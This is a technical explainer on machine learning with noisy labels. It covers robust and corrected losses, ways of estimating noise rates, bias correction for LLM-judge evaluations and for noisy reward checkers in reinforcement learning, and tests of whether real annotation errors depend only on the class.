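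A linear model gives each case a score v, a weighted sum of its features, and predicts the sign of v. The 0–1 loss is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps, so standard methods minimise a smooth convex loss that falls as yv rises, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yv)).

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proves a limit on boosting, which combines simple rules by a weighted vote. For any loss in a broad convex family and any symmetric noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a data set that a linear rule classifies perfectly, but boosting with noisy labels gives 50% error on it.

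Their data set has only four examples, all positive, with two features each. γ is a small positive number:

- One "large margin" example at (1, 0).
- One "puller" at (γ, 5γ).
- Two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ).

The first feature is positive in every example, so its sign alone classifies them all correctly. But the puller and the two penalizers have tiny scores unless the weight on the first feature is large, and a large weight produces a very high loss on any copy of the large-margin example mislabeled as negative. Raising the second weight improves the puller's score with less added loss. The puller's score is five times as sensitive to that weight as each penalizer's, so its effect on the total loss outweighs theirs, and the second weight rises until the penalizers' scores fall below zero.

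With the logistic loss, 10% noise and γ = 0.05, the best weights are about 2.9 and 3.5. The penalizers then score 0.05 × (2.9 − 3.5) = −0.03, so the classifier gets half of the examples wrong.

The noise has changed the probability of a positive label from 1 to 0.9 at each of these points. A model that could give all four examples the same score would fit these probabilities perfectly. A linear model without an intercept cannot, because it must give the large-margin example a much larger score than at least some of the others. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that adding an intercept, a constant added to every score, makes this example trivial. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute the failure to the linear model, not the convex loss. This fits the 2010 paper's explanation that a flexible model can keep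 the loss equally low on all its errors by being equally unsure everywhere. Still, people do use linear models, and neither stopping training early nor limiting the sum of the absolute weights prevents the failure.

### Losses that sum to a constant

The other remedy is to change the loss. Suppose that for any prediction, the losses for all K possible labels add up to a constant C:

Σ_k ℓ(f(x), k) = C

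Papers call these "symmetric losses", which invites confusion with symmetric noise, so "constant-sum" is clearer. Under uniform noise, a label is right with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. The losses for the wrong classes add up to C minus the loss for the true class. If R(f) is the clean risk, the noisy risk is therefore

(1 − ρ)R(f) + (ρ/(K − 1)) × (C − R(f)) = Cρ/(K − 1) + (1 − Kρ/(K − 1)) R(f)

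The first term on the right is the same for every classifier, and the factor before R(f) is positive when ρ is below (K − 1)/K. Noise below that rate therefore doesn't change which of two classifiers has the lower risk. This proof is from Ghosh and colleagues. It works for any model, restricted or not, and doesn't require knowing ρ.

The 0–1 loss is constant-sum, because a prediction is wrong for K − 1 of the K labels. *Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for neural networks, is not constant-sum. If a network gives class j the probability u_j, its loss for label j is −log u_j, which grows without limit as u_j approaches 0. A network that confidently predicts the correct class therefore has a large loss on every wrong label. *Mean absolute error*, 2 − 2u_j, is constant-sum, because its values over all the labels add up to 2K − 2, and it never exceeds 2. When Ghosh and colleagues gave 60% of the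 training images of handwritten digits a wrong label, a small network reached 98% accuracy with mean absolute error and 59% with cross-entropy.

Asymmetric noise is harder to handle. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee for it requires that some available classifier has zero loss on clean data, and they admit that this is restrictive. This requirement rules out ambiguous cases, which are the ones the threshold shift affects. In the earlier example with η̃ = 0.46, most labels are negative, so a model that minimises mean absolute error will also predict "negative".

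Most constant-sum losses are not convex, which makes them harder to minimise. For two classes, van Rooyen and colleagues found that the only convex one, apart from rescaled and shifted versions, is the *unhinged loss*, 1 − yv. A convex loss must be a straight line if the constant minus that loss is also convex. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) explains that the 2010 theorem does not apply to the unhinged loss because this loss can be negative without limit. Large negative losses on confidently correct examples can then offset the losses from wrong labels.

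For a linear model with weights of limited length, minimising the unhinged loss gives weights proportional to the average of yx. Symmetric noise multiplies this average by 1 − 2ρ, which shortens it without changing its direction. On samples from the four-example data set with 40% noise, van Rooyen and colleagues measured an error rate of 0% with this loss and 42% with the *hinge loss*, which is the same except that it never goes below zero. A strong penalty on the sum of squared weights gives other convex losses similar robustness, because it keeps scores near zero, where those losses are almost linear.

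A robust loss can still give a poor classifier. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) constructed another small data set that a line separates perfectly, but the unhinged loss gives 50% error on it even with clean labels. Noise does not increase this error, so the loss still counts as robust. They add that the unhinged loss has done reasonably well on natural data.

### What these losses cost in training

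Training with mean absolute error is slow because its gradient, the signal that adjusts the network, nearly vanishes when the network gives the label a low probability. At the start of training on 100 classes, each class has a probability of about 0.01. The size of the gradient with respect to the label's score is then 0.99 for cross-entropy and about 0.02 for mean absolute error. The small gradient limits the effect of wrong labels, but also of correct labels that the network hasn't learned yet.

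Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured the effect in 2026. Their own loss, α-MAE, combines mean absolute error with a version of the unhinged loss for many classes. Both parts are constant-sum, so the combination is too. The figures are percentages of clean test images classified correctly:

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | α-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric noise | 69.7 | 84.3 | 88.2 |
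| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric noise | 75.4 | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, no added noise | 77.3 | 16.7 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric noise | 47.8 | 7.3 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 45.5 | 5.6 | 42.0 |

On CIFAR-100, mean absolute error performs very poorly even without noise. α-MAE largely fixes this, but does slightly worse than cross-entropy under heavy asymmetric noise. Its settings had been tuned on 80% symmetric noise. With a different learning-rate schedule, α-MAE reached 65.0% under the same heavy asymmetric noise, against 49.1% for cross-entropy. The schedule mattered more than the choice of loss. Taha and colleagues also found that cross-entropy overfits less with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, so some of the advantage of robust losses in earlier comparisons may come from weak baselines.

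Many other losses are compromises between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. Generalized cross-entropy, (1 − u_j^q)/q, approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and is equivalent to mean absolute error at q = 1. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes such mixtures as a trade-off between fitting the data and resisting noise. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), where "asymmetric" describes the loss rather than the noise, instead relaxes the constant-sum condition. Hu and Ma's definition of these losses requires that, when one label is more probable than any other, the best prediction puts all its probability on that label.

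The gains extend to somewhat larger networks and to real label errors. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which is still small by 2026 standards, on 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of images from web searches. Accuracy on WebVision's validation images was 61% with cross-entropy and 74% with a constant-sum version of generalized cross-entropy.

The guarantees concern expected loss over unlimited data, but a large network can memorise the wrong labels in a finite training set. Hu and Ma tracked two robust losses, generalized cross-entropy and a combination that includes an asymmetric loss, on CIFAR-100 with artificial and human label errors. Accuracy on clean test images rose quickly, then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise as the networks began to fit the wrong labels.

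## Correcting class-conditional noise and estimating its rates

Constant-sum losses can be used without knowing the noise rates, but their guarantee for unequal rates doesn't cover ambiguous cases. Knowing ρ₊ and ρ₋ makes it possible to handle these cases too, because class-conditional errors distort the expected loss linearly, and simple algebra can reverse the distortion.

### A loss that is right on average

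Natarajan and colleagues looked for a replacement loss ℓ̃ that depends on the recorded label but whose average over the labelling errors equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Let t be the classifier's score for a case. Weighting each possible label by its probability gives one equation for true positives and one for true negatives:

(1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(t, +1) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1)

ρ₋ ℓ̃(t, +1) + (1 − ρ₋) ℓ̃(t, −1) = ℓ(t, −1)

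Multiplying the first by 1 − ρ₋ and the second by ρ₊, then subtracting, removes ℓ̃(t, −1) and gives ℓ̃(t, +1). The same steps with the roles reversed give ℓ̃(t, −1). Both results fit one formula, in which ρᵧ is the error rate of class y and ρ₋ᵧ is the error rate of the other class:

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) ℓ(t, y) − ρᵧ ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the corrected loss is 1.5ℓ(t, +1) − 0.5ℓ(t, −1) for a recorded positive and about 1.17ℓ(t, −1) − 0.17ℓ(t, +1) for a recorded negative.

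The negative weights cancel the loss that wrong labels add, on average, without correcting any individual label. Among 100 true positives with the same score, the 30 with negative labels wrongly add 30 × 1.17 = 35 times ℓ(t, −1). The 70 with positive labels each subtract half of ℓ(t, −1), which also comes to 35. These terms cancel, leaving 100 times ℓ(t, +1), the same total as if every label were correct.

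For some losses, the correction only adds a term linear in t. The logistic loss satisfies ℓ(t, −1) = ℓ(t, +1) + t, so the corrected loss is ℓ(t, +1) − 0.5t for a recorded positive and ℓ(t, −1) + 0.17t for a recorded negative. Adding a linear term keeps the loss convex, so a logistic regression with this loss is as easy to fit as an ordinary one. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is also convex for any convex loss whose second derivative in t is the same for both labels, which includes the squared loss.

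The hinge loss fails this condition. With the same rates, the corrected hinge loss for a recorded positive has a slope of −1.5 below t = −1, −2 between −1 and 1, and −0.5 above 1. The slope of a convex function never decreases, but this slope falls at t = −1, so the corrected loss is not convex. For linear models with weights of limited length, Natarajan and colleagues show that the average corrected loss is close to a convex function, and that minimising its largest convex lower bound is nearly as good. They note that this bound is generally hard to compute.

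Flexible models face a different problem, because the loss for a recorded positive, ℓ(t, +1) − 0.5t, keeps falling as t grows. If many similar cases share a score, the recorded negatives among them keep that score finite, and the best score gives exactly η(x). But a network large enough to memorise every case can push each score without limit towards its recorded label, and the subtracted terms keep lowering the loss as it does.

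The correction also has a statistical price. Natarajan and colleagues bound how far the classifier's clean risk can exceed the lowest risk available to the model. The part of the bound that reflects the model's flexibility is proportional to

(1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

This factor is 2 for rates of 0.3 and 0.1, and 8 for the disease registry with rates of 0.7 and 0.1. For linear models with weight vectors of limited length, that part of the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so the registry would need 64 times as many labels to get the same guarantee as it would with clean labels. Such bounds are pessimistic. On a synthetic data set with 40% of its labels corrupted, Natarajan and colleagues' methods still classified over 88% of test cases correctly.

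### Other uses of the same two rates

*Label-dependent costs* avoid negative weights. To minimise the error rate, this method gives every recorded positive the weight 1 − α and every recorded negative the weight α, where α = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2 is the corrected threshold on η̃. If ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the weighted error on noisy labels then equals the clean error rate times (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2, plus a constant, so both have the same minimiser. The method works with the hinge loss, and many standard programs accept class weights.

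*Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to unequal costs. If the right threshold on clean data is δ, the matching threshold on η̃ is α = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)δ.

The weights give the right decisions at one threshold but not the right probabilities. Where η = 0.9, a logistic regression with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 outputs 0.73. In the 2013 paper's experiments, the weight was tuned by cross-validation instead of assuming that the rates were known. Tuning it this way requires some care because accuracy on noisy validation labels favours the uncorrected threshold.

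With more than two classes, the transition matrix T replaces the two rates. *Backward correction* multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. With two classes, this gives the unbiased loss again, and the first row of T⁻¹ is (1.5, −0.5). *Forward correction* instead converts the network's predicted probabilities p for the true classes into label probabilities Tᵀp, which the loss compares with the recorded label. Patrini and colleagues introduced both under these names for neural networks in 2017.

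Suppose a network gives a case a 95% chance of being positive, but the recorded label is negative. Ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of −ln 0.05, or 3.0. With forward correction, the predicted chance of a negative label is 1 − (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.1) = 0.33, so the loss is only 1.1. Even if the network were certain the case was positive, the loss would be only −ln 0.3, or 1.2. The corrected loss also never falls below zero, so memorising labels cannot reduce it without limit. However, a loss bounded both above and below cannot be convex, and the method recovers η only if the model is flexible enough to fit η.

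Liu and Tao's 2016 method keeps the ordinary loss but weights each case by the clean probability of its recorded label divided by that label's noisy probability, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?*. Where η = 0.9, η̃ is 0.64, so a recorded positive gets a weight of 0.9/0.64 = 1.41 and a recorded negative 0.1/0.36 = 0.28. These weights resemble those of inverse propensity weighting, but they correct for wrong labels rather than missing ones. The method first needs an estimate of η̃(x), and a weight turns negative if that estimate falls outside the range that the noise rates allow.

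Zhang, Lee and Agarwal (2021), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*, train an ordinary probability model on the noisy labels, multiply its output by the inverse of Tᵀ, and predict the class with the largest result. With two classes, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. In the earlier example, where 30% of each class flips to the next, a case had noisy probabilities of 0.42 for class 1 and 0.46 for class 2. Multiplying by the inverse recovers 0.6 and 0.4, so the method predicts class 1. The corrected values can fall below 0 or above 1 when the estimates are imperfect, but picking the largest doesn't require valid probabilities.

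In their experiments, this did about as well as corrections made during training, and it suits people who cannot change or rerun the training program. It needs good estimates of η̃(x), though, which a network that has memorised its labels doesn't provide. The inverse also magnifies errors. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, an error of 3 percentage points in η̃ becomes 5 points in η, and with the registry's rates it becomes 15.

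### Correcting a proportion

Often the goal is to know how many cases are positive, not which ones. Let θ be the true share of positives and p the recorded share. Averaging the line from η to η̃ over all cases gives p = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)θ + ρ₋, so

θ = (p − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, published in 1978 for disease screening. Medical researchers write it in terms of the test's sensitivity, 1 − ρ₊, and specificity, 1 − ρ₋, and call the denominator Youden's index, or J. In Madrid, 19.5% of discharges carried the diabetes code, so the formula gives (0.195 − 0.015)/0.778 = 23.1%, close to the published estimate of 23.2%.

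The formula doesn't require class-conditional noise if the rates are averages over the same population, but the assumption matters when someone applies the rates elsewhere. If coders in Madrid missed diabetes more often in young patients, the calculation there would still be valid. But a hospital with younger patients would have a higher average ρ₊, so the Madrid rates would give the wrong answer for that hospital.

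### Language-model judges

AI developers often have a language model, the *judge*, mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. The share it marks correct is a recorded share in the sense above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge marks 60% of answers correct for a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and 30% for a model that is always wrong. The judge's share is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

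Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula, with rates estimated from a *calibration set* of answers that people have also marked. If the test set has n answers and the calibration set has m₊ correct and m₋ incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² ρ₋(1 − ρ₋)/m₋ + θ² ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)/m₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)²

The last two terms reflect uncertainty about the rates. Each simulated evaluation used 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Over 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true accuracies, the corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw share almost never did, except near the accuracy where the judge's two biases cancel.

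These intervals are wide, about ±10 percentage points at a true accuracy of 50%. Three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so judging more answers barely narrows them. Averaging 200 human marks would give ±7 points. Lee and colleagues show that a judge whose two error rates are equal is worth using only if those rates are below about 15% and the true accuracy is not too close to 0 or 1. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tried was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

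Lee and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Chatbot Arena win rates of six older models, with 10% of the human votes for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to rank models of similar quality.

Other estimators use the human marks more efficiently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with PPI++. PPI++ starts from the average human mark and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on the test set and its average on the calibration set. If the judge is poor, the multiple can shrink towards zero, leaving the human average, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable when J is small.

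One Rogan–Gladen calibration can serve several models, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them, whereas PPI++ needs human marks on answers from each model. This matters when the calibration set's share of correct answers differs from the test set's. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share from 30% to 70%. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's continuous scores, was off by 14 points at either extreme. When the shares matched, the paper's own method was much more precise.

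A small calibration set can also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film data set MovieLens, the human-marked sample had only three items outside the catalogue from which to estimate the judge's specificity. Three of the four corrected proportions were negative, which happens whenever the recorded share is smaller than the estimated ρ₋.

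### Reward checkers in reinforcement learning

Language models also learn from noisy labels in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model writes several answers to each problem, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Checkers reject some correct answers, at a rate written here as ρ₊, and accept some wrong ones, at rate ρ₋. Many papers on reward checkers use the plus sign for accepted wrong answers instead. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

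A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for the problem from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected gap between the normalised rewards of correct and wrong answers is then proportional to J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. Their equations predict that accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls if J is negative. They found the same change from rising to falling accuracy when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs.

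Their equations also predict that noise slows learning without lowering the final accuracy, but this prediction has held up less well. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* injected errors of both kinds while training two small models on school mathematics, and the accuracy gap persisted despite large increases in computation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, offer an explanation. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise weakens the reward signal but not this penalty, and they prove that training then settles at a lower accuracy.

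El Mansouri and colleagues apply Natarajan and colleagues' correction to the reward. If correct answers are rejected at a rate of 0.3 and wrong ones are accepted at a rate of 0.1, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. However, GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this rescaling. The correction therefore works only with Dr. GRPO, a version that skips the division, or when the division uses an estimate of the clean rewards' standard deviation.

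To estimate the rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing their numbers. In tests of two small models and two checkers with Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy on school mathematics by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, was for Llama-3.2-1B with a checker that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. On programming problems, with a checker that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

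These gains need cautious reading. In Dr. GRPO, using a single pair of rates for all problems only multiplies every reward difference by 1/J, which has much the same effect as a smaller penalty for moving away from the original model. Retuning that penalty may therefore give part of the benefit without a noise model. The results with ordinary GRPO also suggest large variation between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues tried the corrected reward together with its own standard deviation, which by their own argument should change nothing, but accuracy with one checker fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, a larger change than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points from the full correction.

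Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed a backward correction that requires both rates and a forward one that requires only ρ₊. To see why ρ₊ is enough, suppose it is 0.3, and give accepted answers a score of 0.3 and rejected ones −0.7. Correct answers then average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, whatever ρ₋ is. Wrong answers average below zero as long as J is positive, so training moves in the right direction, though ρ₋ still affects how fast.

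To estimate ρ₊ during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. In one test with artificial checker errors that depended on the answer's format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. Forward correction failed even with the true rates, because the errors depended on the question as well as on whether the answer was correct.

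### Why noisy labels do not reveal their own error rates

Suppose that a hospital has millions of records, enough to know η̃(x) exactly, and that it ranges from 0.1 for the healthiest patients to 0.7 for the sickest. The following explanations fit equally well:

| ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Range of the true probability η(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 to 1 |

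More records of the same kind cannot determine the noise rates, because every row implies the same η̃(x) for every patient. The data do show that ρ₋ cannot exceed the lowest value of η̃ and that ρ₊ cannot exceed 1 minus the highest, since otherwise some true probabilities would lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

The last row has the largest rates that the data allow. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) shows that there is exactly one such solution, called maximal denoising, provided that the observed labels are positively correlated with the true ones. This solution is the true one when the two classes are *mutually irreducible*, which means that neither class's feature distribution is a mixture containing some of the other's. Equivalently, η(x) must come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

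### What does fix the rates

An *anchor point* is a case that is certain to belong to one class. At a sure positive, η = 1, so η̃ = 1 − ρ₊. At a sure negative, η̃ = ρ₋. If someone can name such cases, the share of positive labels among cases like them gives the rates. If nobody can name them but they are known to exist, the highest and lowest values of η̃ give the rates instead. Mutual irreducibility is a slightly weaker assumption, because it allows η to approach 0 and 1 without ever reaching them.

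Blanchard and colleagues needed such a condition to tell neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector. Each particle is labeled by the type of source near the detector, but about half of the particles from a neutron source can be gamma rays, so nobody can obtain a pure sample of neutrons to audit. The condition is plausible if some pulse shapes arise almost only from neutrons and others almost only from gamma rays.

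This assumption is much less plausible for many medical predictions. Suppose that the true rates are ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, but the features are only age, weight and family history, so η ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Then η̃ ranges from 0.16 to 0.58, and the anchor method gives ρ₊ = 0.42 and ρ₋ = 0.16. Both estimates are too high because they include uncertainty about the true label as well as labelling error. Correcting with these estimates stretches the true range of 10% to 80% into 0% to 100%, so the riskiest patients appear certain to have the disease.

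Even when anchor points exist, they can be misidentified. The highest estimate of η̃ in a data set may be high only by chance. With several classes, the usual search takes the case with the highest chance of label j as an anchor point for class j. Zhang, Lee and Agarwal show that this can pick a case from the wrong class. If class 1 keeps its label only 40% of the time, but half of class 2 receives label 1, the case most likely to have label 1 is one that certainly belongs to class 2. T-revision uses the cases found this way only for a first estimate of T, then adjusts T along with the classifier during training.

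A *known base rate*, such as the true share of people with a disease from a national survey, gives one equation relating the two noise rates, so it determines one rate only if the other is known. In Madrid, the base rate of 23.2%, the recorded share of 19.5% and ρ₋ = 0.015 imply that ρ₊ is 0.21. Wrongly setting ρ₋ to zero would give a ρ₊ of 0.16.

Both noise rates can be calculated from two groups with different known base rates, provided the noise rates are the same in each group. Suppose 10% of one group and 50% of another have the disease, and 16% and 40% carry the label. The line relating label rate to base rate has slope 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ = (0.40 − 0.16)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.6. Its intercept is ρ₋ = 0.16 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.1, so ρ₊ = 0.3.

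The most direct remedy is an *audited sample*, in which someone establishes the true class of each case. It requires no assumption about the features, and the sampling plan determines how to weight the results. Its weakness is its small size. Even with 747 correct and 747 wrong answers for each checker, El Mansouri and colleagues' theoretical guarantee allowed a relative error of about 18% to 24% in J. Actual errors would usually be far smaller than this worst case, since the standard error of a rate near 0.3 is under 2 percentage points with 747 cases.

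### Confident learning and empirical likelihood

*Confident learning*, which Northcutt and colleagues presented in 2021, uses a classifier to find and count probable label errors. Cross-validation lets the classifier predict each case without having seen its label. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the classifier gives that class among cases labelled with it. If a picture labelled "wolf" has a probability for "dog" above the dog threshold, it counts as a dog mislabelled as a wolf. If it passes the thresholds of several classes, it counts towards the most probable of those classes. The counts give an estimate of T and a list of labels to recheck.

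The thresholds make the method less sensitive to a classifier that is overconfident about one class, but the counts still depend on the classifier's accuracy. If it confidently mistakes a husky for a wolf, the method counts the husky's correct label, "dog", as an error. Zhang, Tian and Li object that confident learning is designed to improve overall accuracy and does not provide the consistent estimates of class shares and probabilities that they need.

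Their own method, from 2026, replaces anchor points with an assumption about shape. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' feature densities is a linear function of the features, or of some chosen transformation of them. Then η(x) follows a logistic curve, and

η̃(x) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) / (1 + e^(−(a + b·x)))

An S-curve that levels off at 0.1 and 0.7 bends differently from one that levels off at 0 and 1, even over a range where neither has levelled off. The curvature therefore identifies the rates without any cases that are certain to be positive or negative. Zhang, Tian and Li prove this for several classes, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others. They assume no particular form, such as a bell curve, for the overall distribution of the features, and model it with *empirical likelihood*, which puts a probability on each observed case.

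The fitting procedure treats the true classes as missing data and alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current rates and curve to calculate each case's chance of being truly positive, given its features and its label. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a case with η = 0.5 and a negative label has a chance of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45) = 25%.
2. Refit the curve by logistic regression, with these chances as weights, and update the rates.

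No round lowers the likelihood. As the amount of data grows, the estimates of the noise rates, class shares and probabilities converge to the true values at the usual statistical speed. In simulations and on real data, the classifiers came close to ones built using the true values.

This works only if the assumed shape is right. If the true risk of a disease levels off at 80% in the oldest patients, the method will attribute the missing 20% to labelling errors, much as the anchor method would. The data also provide little information when η stays in a narrow range, because many different S-curves look almost straight there.

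### What a wrong rate does

Suppose the true rates are ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, and 20% of cases are truly positive. Then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 22% of cases carry a positive label. The table shows what happens when we correct with various assumed rates. The last column gives the threshold on the true probability η above which the corrected classifier predicts "positive". This threshold should be 0.5.

| Assumed ρ₊ | Assumed ρ₋ | Corrected share of positives | Classifier switches at η = |
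|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 20.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 24.0% | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 26.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 12.7% | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | −6.7% | 0.62 |
| No correction | No correction | 22.0% | 0.67 |

Most of these corrections make the estimated proportion less accurate, because the two kinds of labelling error happen to nearly cancel in the raw count. Mistakes in ρ₋ do more damage than mistakes in ρ₊ because four in five cases are negative. An error of one percentage point in ρ₋ shifts the corrected share by about (1 − θ)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) = 1.3 points, while the same error in ρ₊ shifts it by θ/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) = 0.3 points. An audit of 100 true negatives would leave ρ₋ uncertain by about ±6 points, which alone makes the corrected share uncertain by ±8 points.

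Decisions are less sensitive to errors in the assumed rates. Every assumed pair in the table gives a threshold closer to 0.5 than no correction does, even the pair that implies a negative number of patients. The threshold depends only on the difference between the two rates, so overestimating both by the same amount does not change it.

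## Does real labelling error satisfy the assumption?

The corrections in the previous section assume that all examples in a true class have the same error rates. To test this, we have to check whether error rates vary within a class, because class averages don't show that variation.

### Comparing groups within a class

If reviewers have established the true class of every case in a sample, the test has four steps:

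1. Take the cases of one true class.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features, without looking at the recorded labels.
3. Calculate the share of each recorded label in each group.
4. Check whether the shares differ by more than chance would explain.

In the earlier example of dogs and wolves, if we grouped 1,000 true dogs by breed, we would find 35 of the 700 Labradors and 135 of the 300 huskies labelled "wolf". The same error rate for both breeds would give about 119 and 51, so chance cannot explain the difference.

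Grouping the same dogs by age would show no difference in error rates if every age group had the same mix of breeds. So if the test doesn't reject the assumption, that is evidence only about the features used to form the groups, and only about differences large enough to detect. With 100 dogs in a group and an error rate of 17%, the measured rate has a margin of about ±7 points. The test also assumes that the reviewers are right. If they mistake the same huskies for wolves, the test misses those errors. Errors that cluster by annotator or batch can also make a chance difference look significant.

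In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, treating the original labels as true. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each image and were paid three cents per ten images. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. Taking a majority vote among the three, with ties broken at random, lowered the error rate to 9.03%.

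Another set of labels, called "worst", has an error rate of 40.21%. Wei and colleagues built it by keeping a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, even if the other two were right, so it is not a natural sample of mistakes. If three workers had these error rates and made mistakes independently, about 44% of the labels in their "worst" set would be wrong. Even the 18% error rate depends on working conditions. In CIFAR-10H, where annotators had no time limit and attention checks removed the careless ones, about 5% of individual labels are wrong.

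Wei and colleagues grouped the images by using a network trained on the original labels to represent each image numerically, then sorting each class into five clusters. They also generated synthetic labels with the same average transition matrix T as the human labels, but with class-conditional errors. In each cluster, they measured the difference between the human and synthetic label shares. As a baseline, they measured how much the synthetic shares changed when they altered the images slightly and clustered them again. The difference between human and synthetic labels was far larger than this baseline (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). When they tested the ten classes separately, they rejected class-conditional noise at the 5% level for every class except "automobile".

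That p-value exaggerates the certainty because the ten rounds of the comparison altered the images but reused the same human labels, so they were not independent evidence. It also doesn't measure how much the error rates vary. A CIFAR-10 cluster has about 1,000 images, enough for the test to detect differences of a few percentage points.

For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, and 40.20% of the labels were wrong. The test rejected class-conditional noise for the data as a whole, but not for about 50 of the 100 classes. Wei and colleagues conclude that in some classes, human errors may depend only on the class. But each class has only 500 images, so a cluster has about 100, and an error rate near 40% has a margin of error of about ±10 points. In many of those 50 classes, errors may vary with the image by too little for the test to detect.

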